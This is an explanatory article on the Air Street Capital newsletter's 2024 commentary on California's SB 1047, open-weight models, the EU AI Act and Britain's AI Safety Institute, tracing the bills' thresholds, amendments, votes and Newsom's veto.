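# Air Street's Guide to AI newsletter in 2024: SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the "vibe shift" on safety

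## The newsletter, its authors and the policy disputes of 2024

Guide to AI is a monthly newsletter on artificial intelligence from the investor Nathan Benaich and Air Street Capital, the venture capital firm Benaich founded. It covers research, industry, start-ups and policy. In 2024 its authors opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties and liability on developers of the largest AI models. They defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They doubted the value of the European Union's AI Act and of the international summits on AI safety. They also argued that public debate was turning away from existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.

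Much of the technology and venture capital world also opposed SB 1047. The newsletter's dated issues record how one firm in that world reasoned, mostly before the outcomes were known.

### From six readers to 25,000

Benaich holds a doctorate in cancer biology from Cambridge and left the laboratory for investing. In *Interview with Nathan Benaich, Air Street Capital*, he told Martin (2024) that the first issue was an unsolicited email to six friends in 2015. In the issue of 4 February 2024, Air Street Press (2024) dated that email to October and put the readership at almost 25,000. One reason he gave Martin for writing the newsletter is that years of reading AI research help an investor judge ideas. He added that readers want opinion as well as a list of papers and companies, and the newsletter contains plenty of it.

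A typical issue opens with a section on "the (geo)politics of AI", followed by hardware, the larger AI companies, summaries of research papers, and a list of funding rounds and acquisitions. In 2024 the opening section covered copyright lawsuits, American controls on chip exports, merger control and British spending on computing, as well as safety. The August issue left out politics and covered only talks at the firm's own conference (Air Street Press, 2024).

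The newsletter's research pages also contain policy judgements. The February issue summarised an experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which teams role-playing as attackers planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. The RAND researchers suggested that language models "do not substantially increase" the risks of such planning. The newsletter interpreted this more broadly, as showing that the models pose no material biosafety risk, but a single experiment on 2023 models could not establish that.

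Benaich and Alex Chalmers, a colleague at Air Street, jointly signed the February, April, September and November issues. Both names appear at the end with no indication of who wrote what, so a given remark about Brussels or Sacramento could have come from either of them. "I" refers to Benaich, as when he recalls the first six readers or invites researchers to dinner. The policy opinions nearly always use "we".

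The newsletter is one of several Air Street publications. In February 2024 the firm gathered its writing on a single site, Air Street Press, which also carries essays and investment news. In its review of the year, Air Street Press reported 9,000 subscribers and 346,000 views, with a third of its readers in the United States and 18% in the United Kingdom. Guide to AI kept its own mailing list, so the 9,000 figure does not mean that the newsletter had shrunk. For comparison, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, had more than 43,000 subscribers in mid-2024, according to its *California Pushes for AI Legislation*.

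The firm's most widely read work is the State of AI Report, a long annual slide deck that Benaich started in 2018. *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024), the seventh edition, covered policy and safety alongside research and business, and closed with ten forecasts for the following year. Unlike most commentators, Air Street later checks its forecasts against events.

Air Street Press' *Sitemap* (2024) lists ten issues of the newsletter for the year, one for each month from February to December except October, when the annual report came out. Between issues, Air Street Press published essays that argued at length points the newsletter could cover only in a paragraph or two. *The Case for Open Source AI* appeared between the February and March issues, and *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster* between the June and July issues. *Rediscovering the UK's AI ambition* followed later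 in the summer.

By November 2025 the newsletter had been renamed "State of AI", as Benaich noted in *Guide to AI*, and Air Street retitled back issues to match. Some issues are now at two web addresses. The May 2024 issue, for example, appears both as Air Street Press' *Your guide to AI* (2024) and as Air Street Press' *State of AI newsletter* (2024), with the greeting reworded.

### Air Street's interests

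Air Street Capital makes money when young AI companies grow or find buyers. Its $121 million second fund closed in September 2023, and its investments span drug discovery, robotics, defence and office software. Several of these interests are directly relevant to the newsletter's policy commentary.

Acquisitions are the clearest case. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founder of the start-up Inflection and key staff, and agreed to pay the company $650 million in licence fees. The deal closely resembled a takeover but was not one. In the April issue, Air Street Press' *Your guide to AI* (2024), Benaich and Chalmers blamed competition regulators for making ordinary takeovers too hard. They wrote that this was "punishing people for taking risk", including investors. Over the following months, larger companies made deals involving three companies in Air Street's first fund. Amazon hired Adept's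 founders and part of its team, SoftBank took over Graphcore, and Recursion bought Exscientia. The complaint may well be right, but it came from a firm that needed such exits.

Air Street also has an interest in open-source AI. The proceeds of the firm's annual conference, the Research and Applied AI Summit (RAAIS), go to the RAAIS Foundation, a British charity that gives money and computing credits to researchers on open-source projects outside the big laboratories. The firm's interest is also commercial, because a start-up that can download a capable model need not train one or depend on a large laboratory for access. Benaich told Martin that a closed and heavily regulated market would favour a handful of well-funded incumbents. Air Street's start-ups must compete with those incumbents or buy from them. But Air Street also had a stake in how governments treat developers with large budgets,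 because its portfolio includes Poolside, which builds its own AI systems for writing software and raised $500 million in October 2024.

Air Street lobbies openly. In the podcast *Air Street Press*, Benaich lists "campaigning for policy change" among the firm's activities since its earliest days. One campaign is Spinout.fyi, which MIT Technology Review describes as an effort to improve how university spinouts, companies built on academic research, are created, starting with open data on their deal terms. Air Street also urged the British government to reform defence procurement, in a submission to its Strategic Defence Review, while holding a stake in Lambda Automata, a maker of surveillance and targeting equipment. The firm publishes its submissions to governments and its notes for meetings with policymakers, so readers can check what it asked for.

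The newsletter itself discloses Air Street's investments less consistently. The April issue named Air Street among the investors in Profluent, a company that designs proteins with AI. The February issue introduced Adept as "our friends" and ranked its new model third in the world among those that handle both images and text, without mentioning that Air Street owned part of the company. It also listed a funding round for CellVoyant, another Air Street investment, but named only the lead investor. In 2024, the phrase "our friends at" often preceded the name of a company in which the firm or Benaich had invested.

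Air Street's interest in the industry does not make its arguments wrong, and the newsletter did not simply repeat the industry's positions. In the September issue, for instance, Air Street Press advised AI companies to settle with the artists and publishers who were suing them, which would cost the industry a lot of money. Such advice deserves some extra trust, while warnings that a rule will crush start-ups deserve somewhat less until there is evidence from outside the firm.

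### What 2023 left behind

The disputes of 2024 followed a year of unusual alarm about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The laboratories did not pause, but the large companies spent the year professing concern about safety and support for regulation, which the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* later described with some bitterness.

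On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among many other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the federal government. The requirement applied to models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeded 10^26.

For language models there is a common rule of thumb for this number:

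C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Llama 3, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2024, had 70 billion parameters in its larger initial version and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold. The order was therefore aimed at models trained with far more compute than the best open ones of that spring.

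The measure is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities show up only in testing, if then. Officials use it as a proxy for identifying frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. How good a proxy it is became one of the main disputes over SB 1047, whose drafters adopted the same figure. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Profluent works in that field, so Air Street had a stake in this threshold too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

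Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the United States announced its own. Benaich and Chalmers began disparagingly calling the United Kingdom "safety island".

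### The disputes of 2024 by date

- February: The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, asked for public comment on the risks and benefits of open-weight models.

- 13 March: The European Parliament approved the AI Act. Benaich and Chalmers had told readers on 4 February that the Act had cleared the legislative process, which was premature. National governments had agreed on the text, but the formal votes were still to come.

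- 1 April: The British and American governments agreed to align the ways their safety institutes test models.

- 21 May: The California Senate passed SB 1047 and sent it to the State Assembly, according to Orrick's *California Looks to Regulate Cutting-Edge Frontier AI Models* (2024). On the same day EU ministers gave the AI Act its final approval and the second AI safety summit opened in Seoul. The June issue, which the site now carries as Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2024), covered both the summit and the California bill.

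- 4 July: The Labour Party won the British general election, and the safety institute lost its patron, Rishi Sunak. In the July issue Air Street Press wondered whether the new government would give it the same resources and attention.

- 1 August: The AI Act entered into force, with most of its duties to follow in stages.

- 28 August: The California Assembly passed an amended SB 1047, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day.

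- 29 September: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2024) reported.

- 24 October: The White House issued the first National Security Memorandum on AI. In the November issue Air Street Press found little in it that was revolutionary, but took it as a sign that Washington still saw AI as a geopolitical contest.

- 5 November: Donald Trump won the presidential election, having said repeatedly that he would dismantle Biden's AI policy, according to the Maxwell School's *Ekbia Speaks With TechCrunch About Trump's Victory* (2024).

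- 20 November: An international network of AI safety institutes met for the first time, in San Francisco. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024) traced the plan for it to the Seoul summit.

- 5 December: Trump named David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as White House lead on AI and cryptocurrency, as the December edition of FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024) recorded.

Air Street was cautious about predicting the election's effects. Two weeks after the vote, in Air Street Press' *State of AI outtakes #3*, it dismissed the contrast between a "responsible" outgoing administration and an "anti-safety" incoming one as almost cartoonish. The December issue, Air Street Press' *The State of AI* (2024), made no prediction. It said that optimists and pessimists could each find appointees and old quotations to support their view, and that nobody yet knew what a Trump presidency would mean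 for AI.

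## California's SB 1047 and open-weight models

Air Street opposed SB 1047 largely because it expected the bill to harm open-weight models. A few months earlier, Air Street Press' *The case for open source AI* had explained why those models mattered.

That essay's most concrete arguments are commercial. Air Street knew of start-ups whose products regularly broke when the supplier of a closed model updated it. Air Street also expected that a few large companies would charge what they liked if they controlled all the best models, and would use safety as the excuse.

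On safety, Air Street put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. It argued that nobody had shown that a model trained on public text gave an attacker much more than a search engine did, and that an attacker with written instructions for a bioweapon would still need a laboratory. Users kept finding ways around the safeguards of closed models. Outside researchers had used open models to study how models represent concepts and how training on human feedback changes them.

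The point about research is strong, since much of this work needs access to the weights. The comparison with open-source software is weaker, though *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (Siegel, 2026) was still making it two years later. Programmers can read published code line by line and correct it in an update, but nobody can read 70 billion parameters that way. A developer who later discovers a dangerous ability in published weights cannot recall them.

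In the autumn, reports emerged that China's People's Liberation Army had built a military model on Meta's Llama. In Air Street Press' *The state of AI 2024 November* (2024), Benaich and Chalmers conceded that Llama probably made the army's job slightly easier, but thought China could easily have built an equivalent. Meta correctly insisted that its terms forbade military use, but such terms offer little protection once a foreign army has a copy.

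### The replies to the federal consultation

In February, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on open-weight models, and most of the large laboratories replied. Air Street Press sorted the replies by position in its April issue. Meta and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI defended openness, Google DeepMind sought a middle position, and OpenAI avoided specifics. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wanted regulation sooner.

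Air Street was more interested in what the replies left out. All the main laboratories except Meta seemed to accept that governments would one day regulate such models, but none would say what capability should trigger regulation or commit to a rule on liability for misuse. Air Street compared this to Facebook's earlier open-ended offer to accept regulation, which the company later regretted. In July, the NTIA itself recommended that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them. Meta did not remain the exception for long. By August 2025, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) was criticising both Meta and OpenAI for recent moves away from openness.

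SB 1047 contained both of the things that the laboratories had avoided, a threshold and a liability rule.

### The bill and its moving threshold

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #42* acknowledged that the center's political arm co-sponsored the bill. The May version required the developer of a sufficiently large model, called a covered model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specifying tests, all before training began. The developer also had to certify its compliance every year, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency called the Frontier Model Division.

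A developer could avoid most of these duties by establishing that the model had no "hazardous capability". The bill defined this as the ability to enable mass casualties through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or similarly severe harms.

The May text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained above that threshold in 2024. In the June issue, Air Street Press objected that compute and performance are different things. Citing Rohan Pandey of the start-up Reworkd, it warned that one poorly trained large model could make the performance threshold very low, and that a big company might release such a model on purpose to burden its rivals.

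Llama 3 70B was trained with about a sixteenth of the threshold compute, so only the performance clause could have covered it. It very probably would not have qualified, because it would have had to match what a developer in 2024 could achieve with sixteen times as much compute. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the bill's campaign site, described covered models as "substantially more powerful than any model that exists today".

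But the benchmark was fixed at 2024, while training methods keep improving. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every year. Since 16 = 2^4, a new model with Llama 3 70B's compute budget would fall under the clause after about four years. Meta had also announced a larger Llama 3, with more than 400 billion parameters. Trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, a model of 400 billion parameters would take

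C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is less than three times below the threshold. On the same assumption, a developer repeating that run about eighteen months later would have produced a covered model. Air Street was therefore right that the clause would reach smaller models over time. Supporters could answer that this was its purpose, because a fixed amount of compute buys more capability each year and the danger comes from the capability.

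The scenario of a deliberately bad model is less convincing. Training one would have cost roughly $100 million by the campaign's estimate, and the words "reasonably be expected" gave a court grounds to ignore an abnormal result. Air Street's example of a model trained suboptimally for good reasons was Llama 3. Air Street Press had explained in the May issue that Meta trained both sizes on far more text than is efficient, which produced small models that perform well. But an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 2,000 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, roughly 140 times what Meta used, so no developer was likely to lower the bar that way.

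On 5 June the legislature replaced the performance clause with a second condition, that the compute must cost more than $100 million at market prices. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* attributed the change to the same worry about smaller models that Air Street had raised. The cost test had the opposite effect to the clause it replaced, because as computing became cheaper, models trained with more than 10^26 operations would no longer have been covered by the bill.

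### Shutdown, proof and other people's misuse

Air Street's remaining objections were to what the bill would require of developers of covered models. Air Street made them in the June issue and in the Air Street Press essay that followed, *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*. The essay quotes only the bill's wording from before 5 June, but the legislature changed most of the provisions it criticizes, some of them twice.

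| Provision | May text | Text of 5 June | Final text, after the August amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same until 2027, plus some costly fine-tuned versions of covered models |
| Shutdown | All copies held by "a person" | Copies held by the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster | Copies the developer controls |
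| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Versions modified by others | Remain tied to the original developer | Separate if fine-tuning takes over 25% of the original compute | Separate if fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |

Air Street warned in its June issue that every covered model would need a remote kill switch and a way to delete all copies, which is impossible once the weights are public. This exaggerated the May text, which required a developer to be able to stop the model, not delete it, and exempted models shown to lack hazardous capabilities. The worry was still reasonable, because "a person" in the bill could mean anyone with a copy. The June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models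 Act* (2024) narrowed the duty and excluded models obtained under a licence offered to all on the same terms, which describes most open releases. The version that the Legislature finally passed removed the objection by requiring a developer to shut down only what it controlled.

The essay also objected that developers would have to prove a series of negatives, a standard that would be hard for search engines and well-stocked libraries to meet. The comparison overlooks part of the definition, under which a capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". A model therefore had no hazardous capability if a library would serve an attacker equally well.

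Air Street's criticism of the standard of proof was better supported. Under the May text, a developer seeking an exemption had to rule out the possibility that a model might even "come close" to a hazardous capability, including after outside experts had modified it. The June text required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. By August the standard was reasonable care, which is familiar from ordinary negligence law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* had already noted that Californians are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

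The hardest problem for open models was responsibility for other people's misuse, and the amendments did not solve it. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the June rule left the original developer responsible for a modified version unless the fine-tuning took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, about four times the training compute of Llama 3 70B. The August amendments raised this threshold slightly. Almost no one adapting an open model for a product uses that much compute. The amendments protected start-ups that fine-tune models, including the kind Air Street funds, but the company that released the weights still had to take reasonable care against misuse by others.

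A closed developer can watch how customers use its model and cut them off, while an open developer has to take all its precautions before release. The bill would therefore have burdened open models more, even in its final form. Meta's Rob Sherman told lawmakers in a letter, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

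The best reply is that the extra burden follows from the extra risk. If nobody can recall a model after its release, its developer should look for dangerous abilities beforehand, and the bill required this only of developers spending more than $100 million on a training run. The bill did not prescribe detailed technical standards. TheZvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that most of the requirements amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. Pillsbury's *SB 1047 California AI laws* (2024) put the maximum penalty at 10% of the cost of the training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a model just above the cost threshold, that is $10 million and then $30 million. These penalties would have mattered little to Meta, though civil claims after a catastrophe could have been far larger.

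Supporters also disputed that the bill would centralise the industry. They pointed to its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and start-ups cheap access to the hardware they lacked.

The June issue made an unsupported claim about one of the bill's supporters. It reported, without citing a document, that the Center for AI Safety had previously called for a ban on models scoring above 70 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. SB 1047 contained no such rule. Air Street may have confused the organisation with the similarly named Center for AI Policy, which also supported the bill, but this is only a guess, since the April issue had named the Center for AI Policy correctly. That group's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024) quoted Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had called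 the bill "remarkably light-touch". The essay dropped the MMLU figure and made a vaguer accusation, credited to the anonymous blogger 1a3orn, that several safety groups, including the Center for AI Safety, in effect wanted to ban many open models, such as Llama 2.

### Air Street's advice to its own side

The second half of the essay criticises the bill's opponents. Air Street thought safety groups had won the early rounds by building think tanks, publishing research and bringing legislators specific proposals, while their opponents argued among themselves on X.

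The essay advised opponents to stop relying on regulatory capture, the argument that large companies were using safety rules to crush smaller competitors. Air Street accepted that companies try this, but said large technology companies had mostly failed to shape the rules imposed on them. Its example was GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which they would have blocked if they could. It also thought the argument took too long to explain, and that legislators would resent hearing that their allies had duped them. Above all, the argument did not fit SB 1047, because the large companies had not lobbied for it. Anyone who blamed them would have to switch to explaining effective altruism to a regulator, which the essay doubted would work.

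This was a change of approach for Air Street. Its essay on open source had made nearly the same argument, warning of "regulation that will advantage entrenched interests". In June it still argued that the bill would help large companies, but no longer treated that effect as evidence of a motive. The distinction between effect and motive is sound, and many of the bill's critics did not make it.

Air Street also had doubts about the slogan that governments should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. It found the slogan partly true and usefully short, but pointed out that governments already regulate some technologies directly, including radio frequencies, combustion engines and encryption standards.

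In the essay, Air Street advised opponents of such bills to answer safety groups' best research as if the groups were acting in good faith, even if they doubted it. It also advised them to collect evidence from founders, as it had done in its campaign on university spinouts, and to name particular research that a bill would prevent. They should also propose an alternative, since legislators facing a new technology will rarely agree to do nothing. Air Street's example of success was Mistral, a French start-up that had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. Air Street did not entirely follow its own advice on good faith, since the same essay accused safety groups of a "sleight of hand" that they hoped an uninformed audience would miss.

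### The votes and the veto

The essay's title treated the bill's passage as a disaster that had already happened, and the early votes supported that view. The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). AI Political Pulse's *AI policy flame wars* explained that the industry had little leverage because trade unions gave more to many legislators than technology investors did, and because AI companies employed few people in most districts.

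Opponents of the bill emerged over the summer. Transformer reported that by 9 August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had attacked it in *Fortune* without disclosing a conflict of interest involving a new AI company, and that Representative Zoe Lofgren had told Wiener it would not be good for California. Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. OpenAI argued that this kind of regulation should be left to the federal government (Friedland, 2024, *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation, SB 1047*).

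Anthropic instead sent a list of changes. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reported that the company wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, remove references to perjury and limit penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that met several of these requests. In the September issue, Air Street Press said Anthropic had come round "rather grudgingly". It also said the planned oversight body had gone, which was only partly true because a smaller Board of Frontier Models remained.

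The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate agreed 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the bill had become milder. The opponents lost both votes heavily, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

Newsom had voiced one of Air Street's concerns on 17 September, when he spoke of a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to the law firm Covington & Burling. In his veto message, he instead warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting.

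The first reason conflicts with Air Street's earlier complaint that the May text might cover too many smaller models. The second is close to the slogan about regulating uses that Air Street had considered weak.

The defeat therefore supports only part of the essay's diagnosis. Specific proposals worked, as Anthropic's list showed, although Anthropic was negotiating changes to the bill rather than trying to defeat it. Direct appeals by prominent people may have mattered more than anything posted on X, but the public record does not show what persuaded Newsom. The arguments in his veto message were not the ones Air Street had ranked highest. The newsletter did not revisit the question in its first issue after the veto. In November it mentioned the bill only in a joke about Anthropic urging governments to pass "something like SB1047, but not SB1047".

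### What survived in SB 53

That joke turned out to be a fair description of California's next law. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, co-led by Li. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In September 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which turned those recommendations into law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

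SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and the plan for CalCompute. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law dropped the shutdown requirement, the duty of reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and the requirement that cloud companies check large customers. Penalties are at most $1 million per violation and apply to failures to disclose, report or follow a published framework, not to harm that someone else causes with a model.

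SB 53 contains none of the provisions that Air Street attacked in June 2024. It lets a company publish a frontier model's weights without being responsible for every later modification, but requires the company to disclose how it assessed the risks. Air Street had also feared that other states would copy California. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, sought in December 2025 to replace the text of her state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, with wording taken directly from SB 53.

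## The EU AI Act and the UK AI Safety Institute

While California debated a bill for the largest AI models, the European Union finished the AI Act, which covers many commercial uses of AI. The Act bans a few practices and places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models. France resisted those rules until early February 2024.

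In the February issue, Air Street Press reported that French opposition had collapsed. All sides had accepted transparency rules for every general-purpose model and further duties for the riskier ones. It also announced, prematurely, that the Act had cleared the legislative process. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View March 2024* (2024) called even Parliament's vote in March only "almost the final step".

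Air Street was more accurate about what would follow. It expected long disputes over interpretation and a lot of secondary legislation, and it thought national experts at the new AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the rules for models, would add to the disputes. By August 2024 the technical standards meant to help companies comply were about eight months late, as Simmons & Simmons noted.

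The February issue also cited President Macron's warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Air Street was directly criticizing EU merger control, which had just led Amazon to abandon its $1.4 billion purchase of the robot vacuum maker iRobot. But the passage immediately followed one on the AI Act, and the same worry applies to both.

### The rules for general-purpose models

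The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
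| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk testing and reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

The exemption for open-source models is narrow. The French open-source consultancy inno3 called it "largely formal" because the copyright and training-data duties remain. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 is below the threshold for systemic risk, but a 400-billion-parameter version would be above it and could not use the exemption. Even the smaller model might not qualify, because the Act requires a free and open licence and Meta's terms restrict what users may do. inno3 warned that developers could still describe models with such restrictions as open.

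Enforcement may also be difficult. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argued in *Free, Open, and Untouchable* that developers declare their own compliance with the open-source rules, that regulators cannot verify it, and that developers outside Europe face no meaningful consequences for ignoring the rules.

Air Street did not object to transparency in general. In the June issue, Air Street Press summarised a Stanford index that scored 14 developers on how much they disclosed about their models. The average score had risen from 37 to 58 out of 100 in seven months, but developers still disclosed little about their data. The Stanford researchers wanted developers to publish transparency reports and policymakers to consider intervening where secrecy persisted. Air Street thought this was fair. The Act intervenes in this way by requiring a summary of training data.

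### Mistral's campaign

Mistral had wanted more than a narrow exemption. During the negotiations, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared general-purpose models to the programming language C in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison posted on his blog. Mensch argued that people can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware and not the language. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, also helped Mistral and argued that the Act could kill the company.

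In its essay on SB 1047, Air Street Press cited this campaign as proof that opponents of regulation could win if they set a realistic goal. It credited Mistral with changing some of the Act's worst provisions on open models, and said the campaign focused on competitiveness and the threat to small businesses. Yet Mensch's comparison with C is a version of the slogan about regulating uses, which the same essay found less robust than it sounds.

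In late February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would provide computing power, sell Mistral's premium models through its cloud service and invest €15 million through a loan that could convert into shares. European lawmakers said Mistral had duped them into weakening the Act for the sake of a European champion. Green members of the European Parliament questioned the ethics of the deal, according to Euronews.

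In the March issue, Air Street Press was baffled by the outrage. It argued that a ten-month-old company needed an established partner to reach customers, and that Mistral could work with an American company and still sincerely believe that people overstated the risks of language models. This is a good answer to the charge that Mistral had argued in bad faith about safety. But the lawmakers complained that they had made concessions to strengthen European companies, and Mistral had then sought its partner in the United States. The March issue also noted that Mistral's new flagship model was closed, so the exemption for open models would not have covered it. The June essay, which recommended Mistral's methods, did not mention that the lawmakers soon felt cheated.

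### What the Act costs and what it protects

The main question is whether binding rules this early harm Europe more than they protect it. Supporters of the Act, writing in Fortune (2025), called the argument about innovation a red herring from large technology companies. They said bureaucracy across the single market is what holds back European start-ups, and removing AI safeguards would not fix that. They cited Bengio, who saw the guidelines then being prepared for general-purpose models as a way to avoid a patchwork of national rules. They added that, in practice, global giants would be the ones using those guidelines.

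In *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act*, Garicano wanted the law repealed. In Garicano's examples, an AI bank teller needs two human monitors, and a start-up with an AI tutor must produce impact assessments and certificates, monitor the product for as long as it exists and undergo audits. At least 50 authorities would share supervision.

Most of the evidence on costs comes from surveys of the companies affected. The law firm Burges Salmon summarised an early survey in which about half of the start-ups expected the high-risk rules to cost them €160,000 to €330,000, in line with the EU's own estimate, and 19% expected more. Half feared that the Act would slow innovation in Europe, and 16% would consider leaving the EU or giving up AI development. Burges Salmon pointed out that companies that left would still be subject to the Act if they sold in the EU.

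This is also the best answer to Macron's warning. The Act applies to what companies sell in Europe, wherever they make it. Europe imports most of its frontier models and has as much reason to regulate them as it does imported cars.

An industry survey from February 2026 found that 58% of developers in the EU and UK had delayed a launch because of regulation, according to TechRound's *Experts Comment*. This is weak evidence about the Act, because the survey includes British developers, for whom the Act matters only when they sell in the EU, and because most of the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect. TechRound's stronger point is that the duties depend on the product rather than the company's size, so a three-person company that sells a tool for screening CVs faces the same high-risk requirements as one with 10,000 employees.

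In the newsletter's September issue, Air Street Press reported that the German company Aleph Alpha had trained a model specifically to comply with EU rules on copyright and data protection, and that the model consistently did worse than a slightly larger Llama model. But the issue also covered Mistral, another European company subject to the same rules, which had just done very well in a public ranking of models' coding ability.

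The Commission has proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026. The proposal would tie them more closely to the availability of standards and guidance, with final dates in 2027 and 2028, according to Burges Salmon. This partly vindicates the critics. It is also the opposite of what Mensch had asked for, because it would delay the rules for uses, while the rules for models began to apply in August 2025.

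Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act now places less of a special burden on developers of frontier models than it seemed to in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described American state laws and international approaches as converging on safety frameworks that developers must publish and follow. The evidence of harm to European start-ups is mostly about high-risk uses, which the February issue did not discuss. Nobody has yet measured the protection the Act provides, so whether it justifies the burden remains a matter of judgement.

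### "Safety island"

Britain has no comparable powers over the developers of frontier models and depends on their consent. In May 2023, Prime Minister Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise the government access to their models before release, though the technical details were not settled, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Officials asked for the models' weights, but the companies firmly refused, so officials settled for testing through a chat interface. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, because some researchers worried that a company that could see the tests could alter its model to pass them. Officials concluded that good relations with the companies mattered more than pressing them.

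The AI Safety Institute (AISI) took over this work in November 2023 with £100 million, around ten times the budget of its American counterpart. The newsletter was critical of British policy for most of the following year. In March it complained that the government had spent a year consulting on AI regulation, received 409 responses and barely changed its position. The only real development was an official statement that highly capable models would probably need regulation once they passed an unspecified threshold.

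In the April issue, Air Street Press found little new in the British and American institutes' agreement to align their testing. This was fair, because the UK government had already announced a partnership between them when it launched AISI. But the partnership did lead to joint work. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, before its release, and gave the company their findings.

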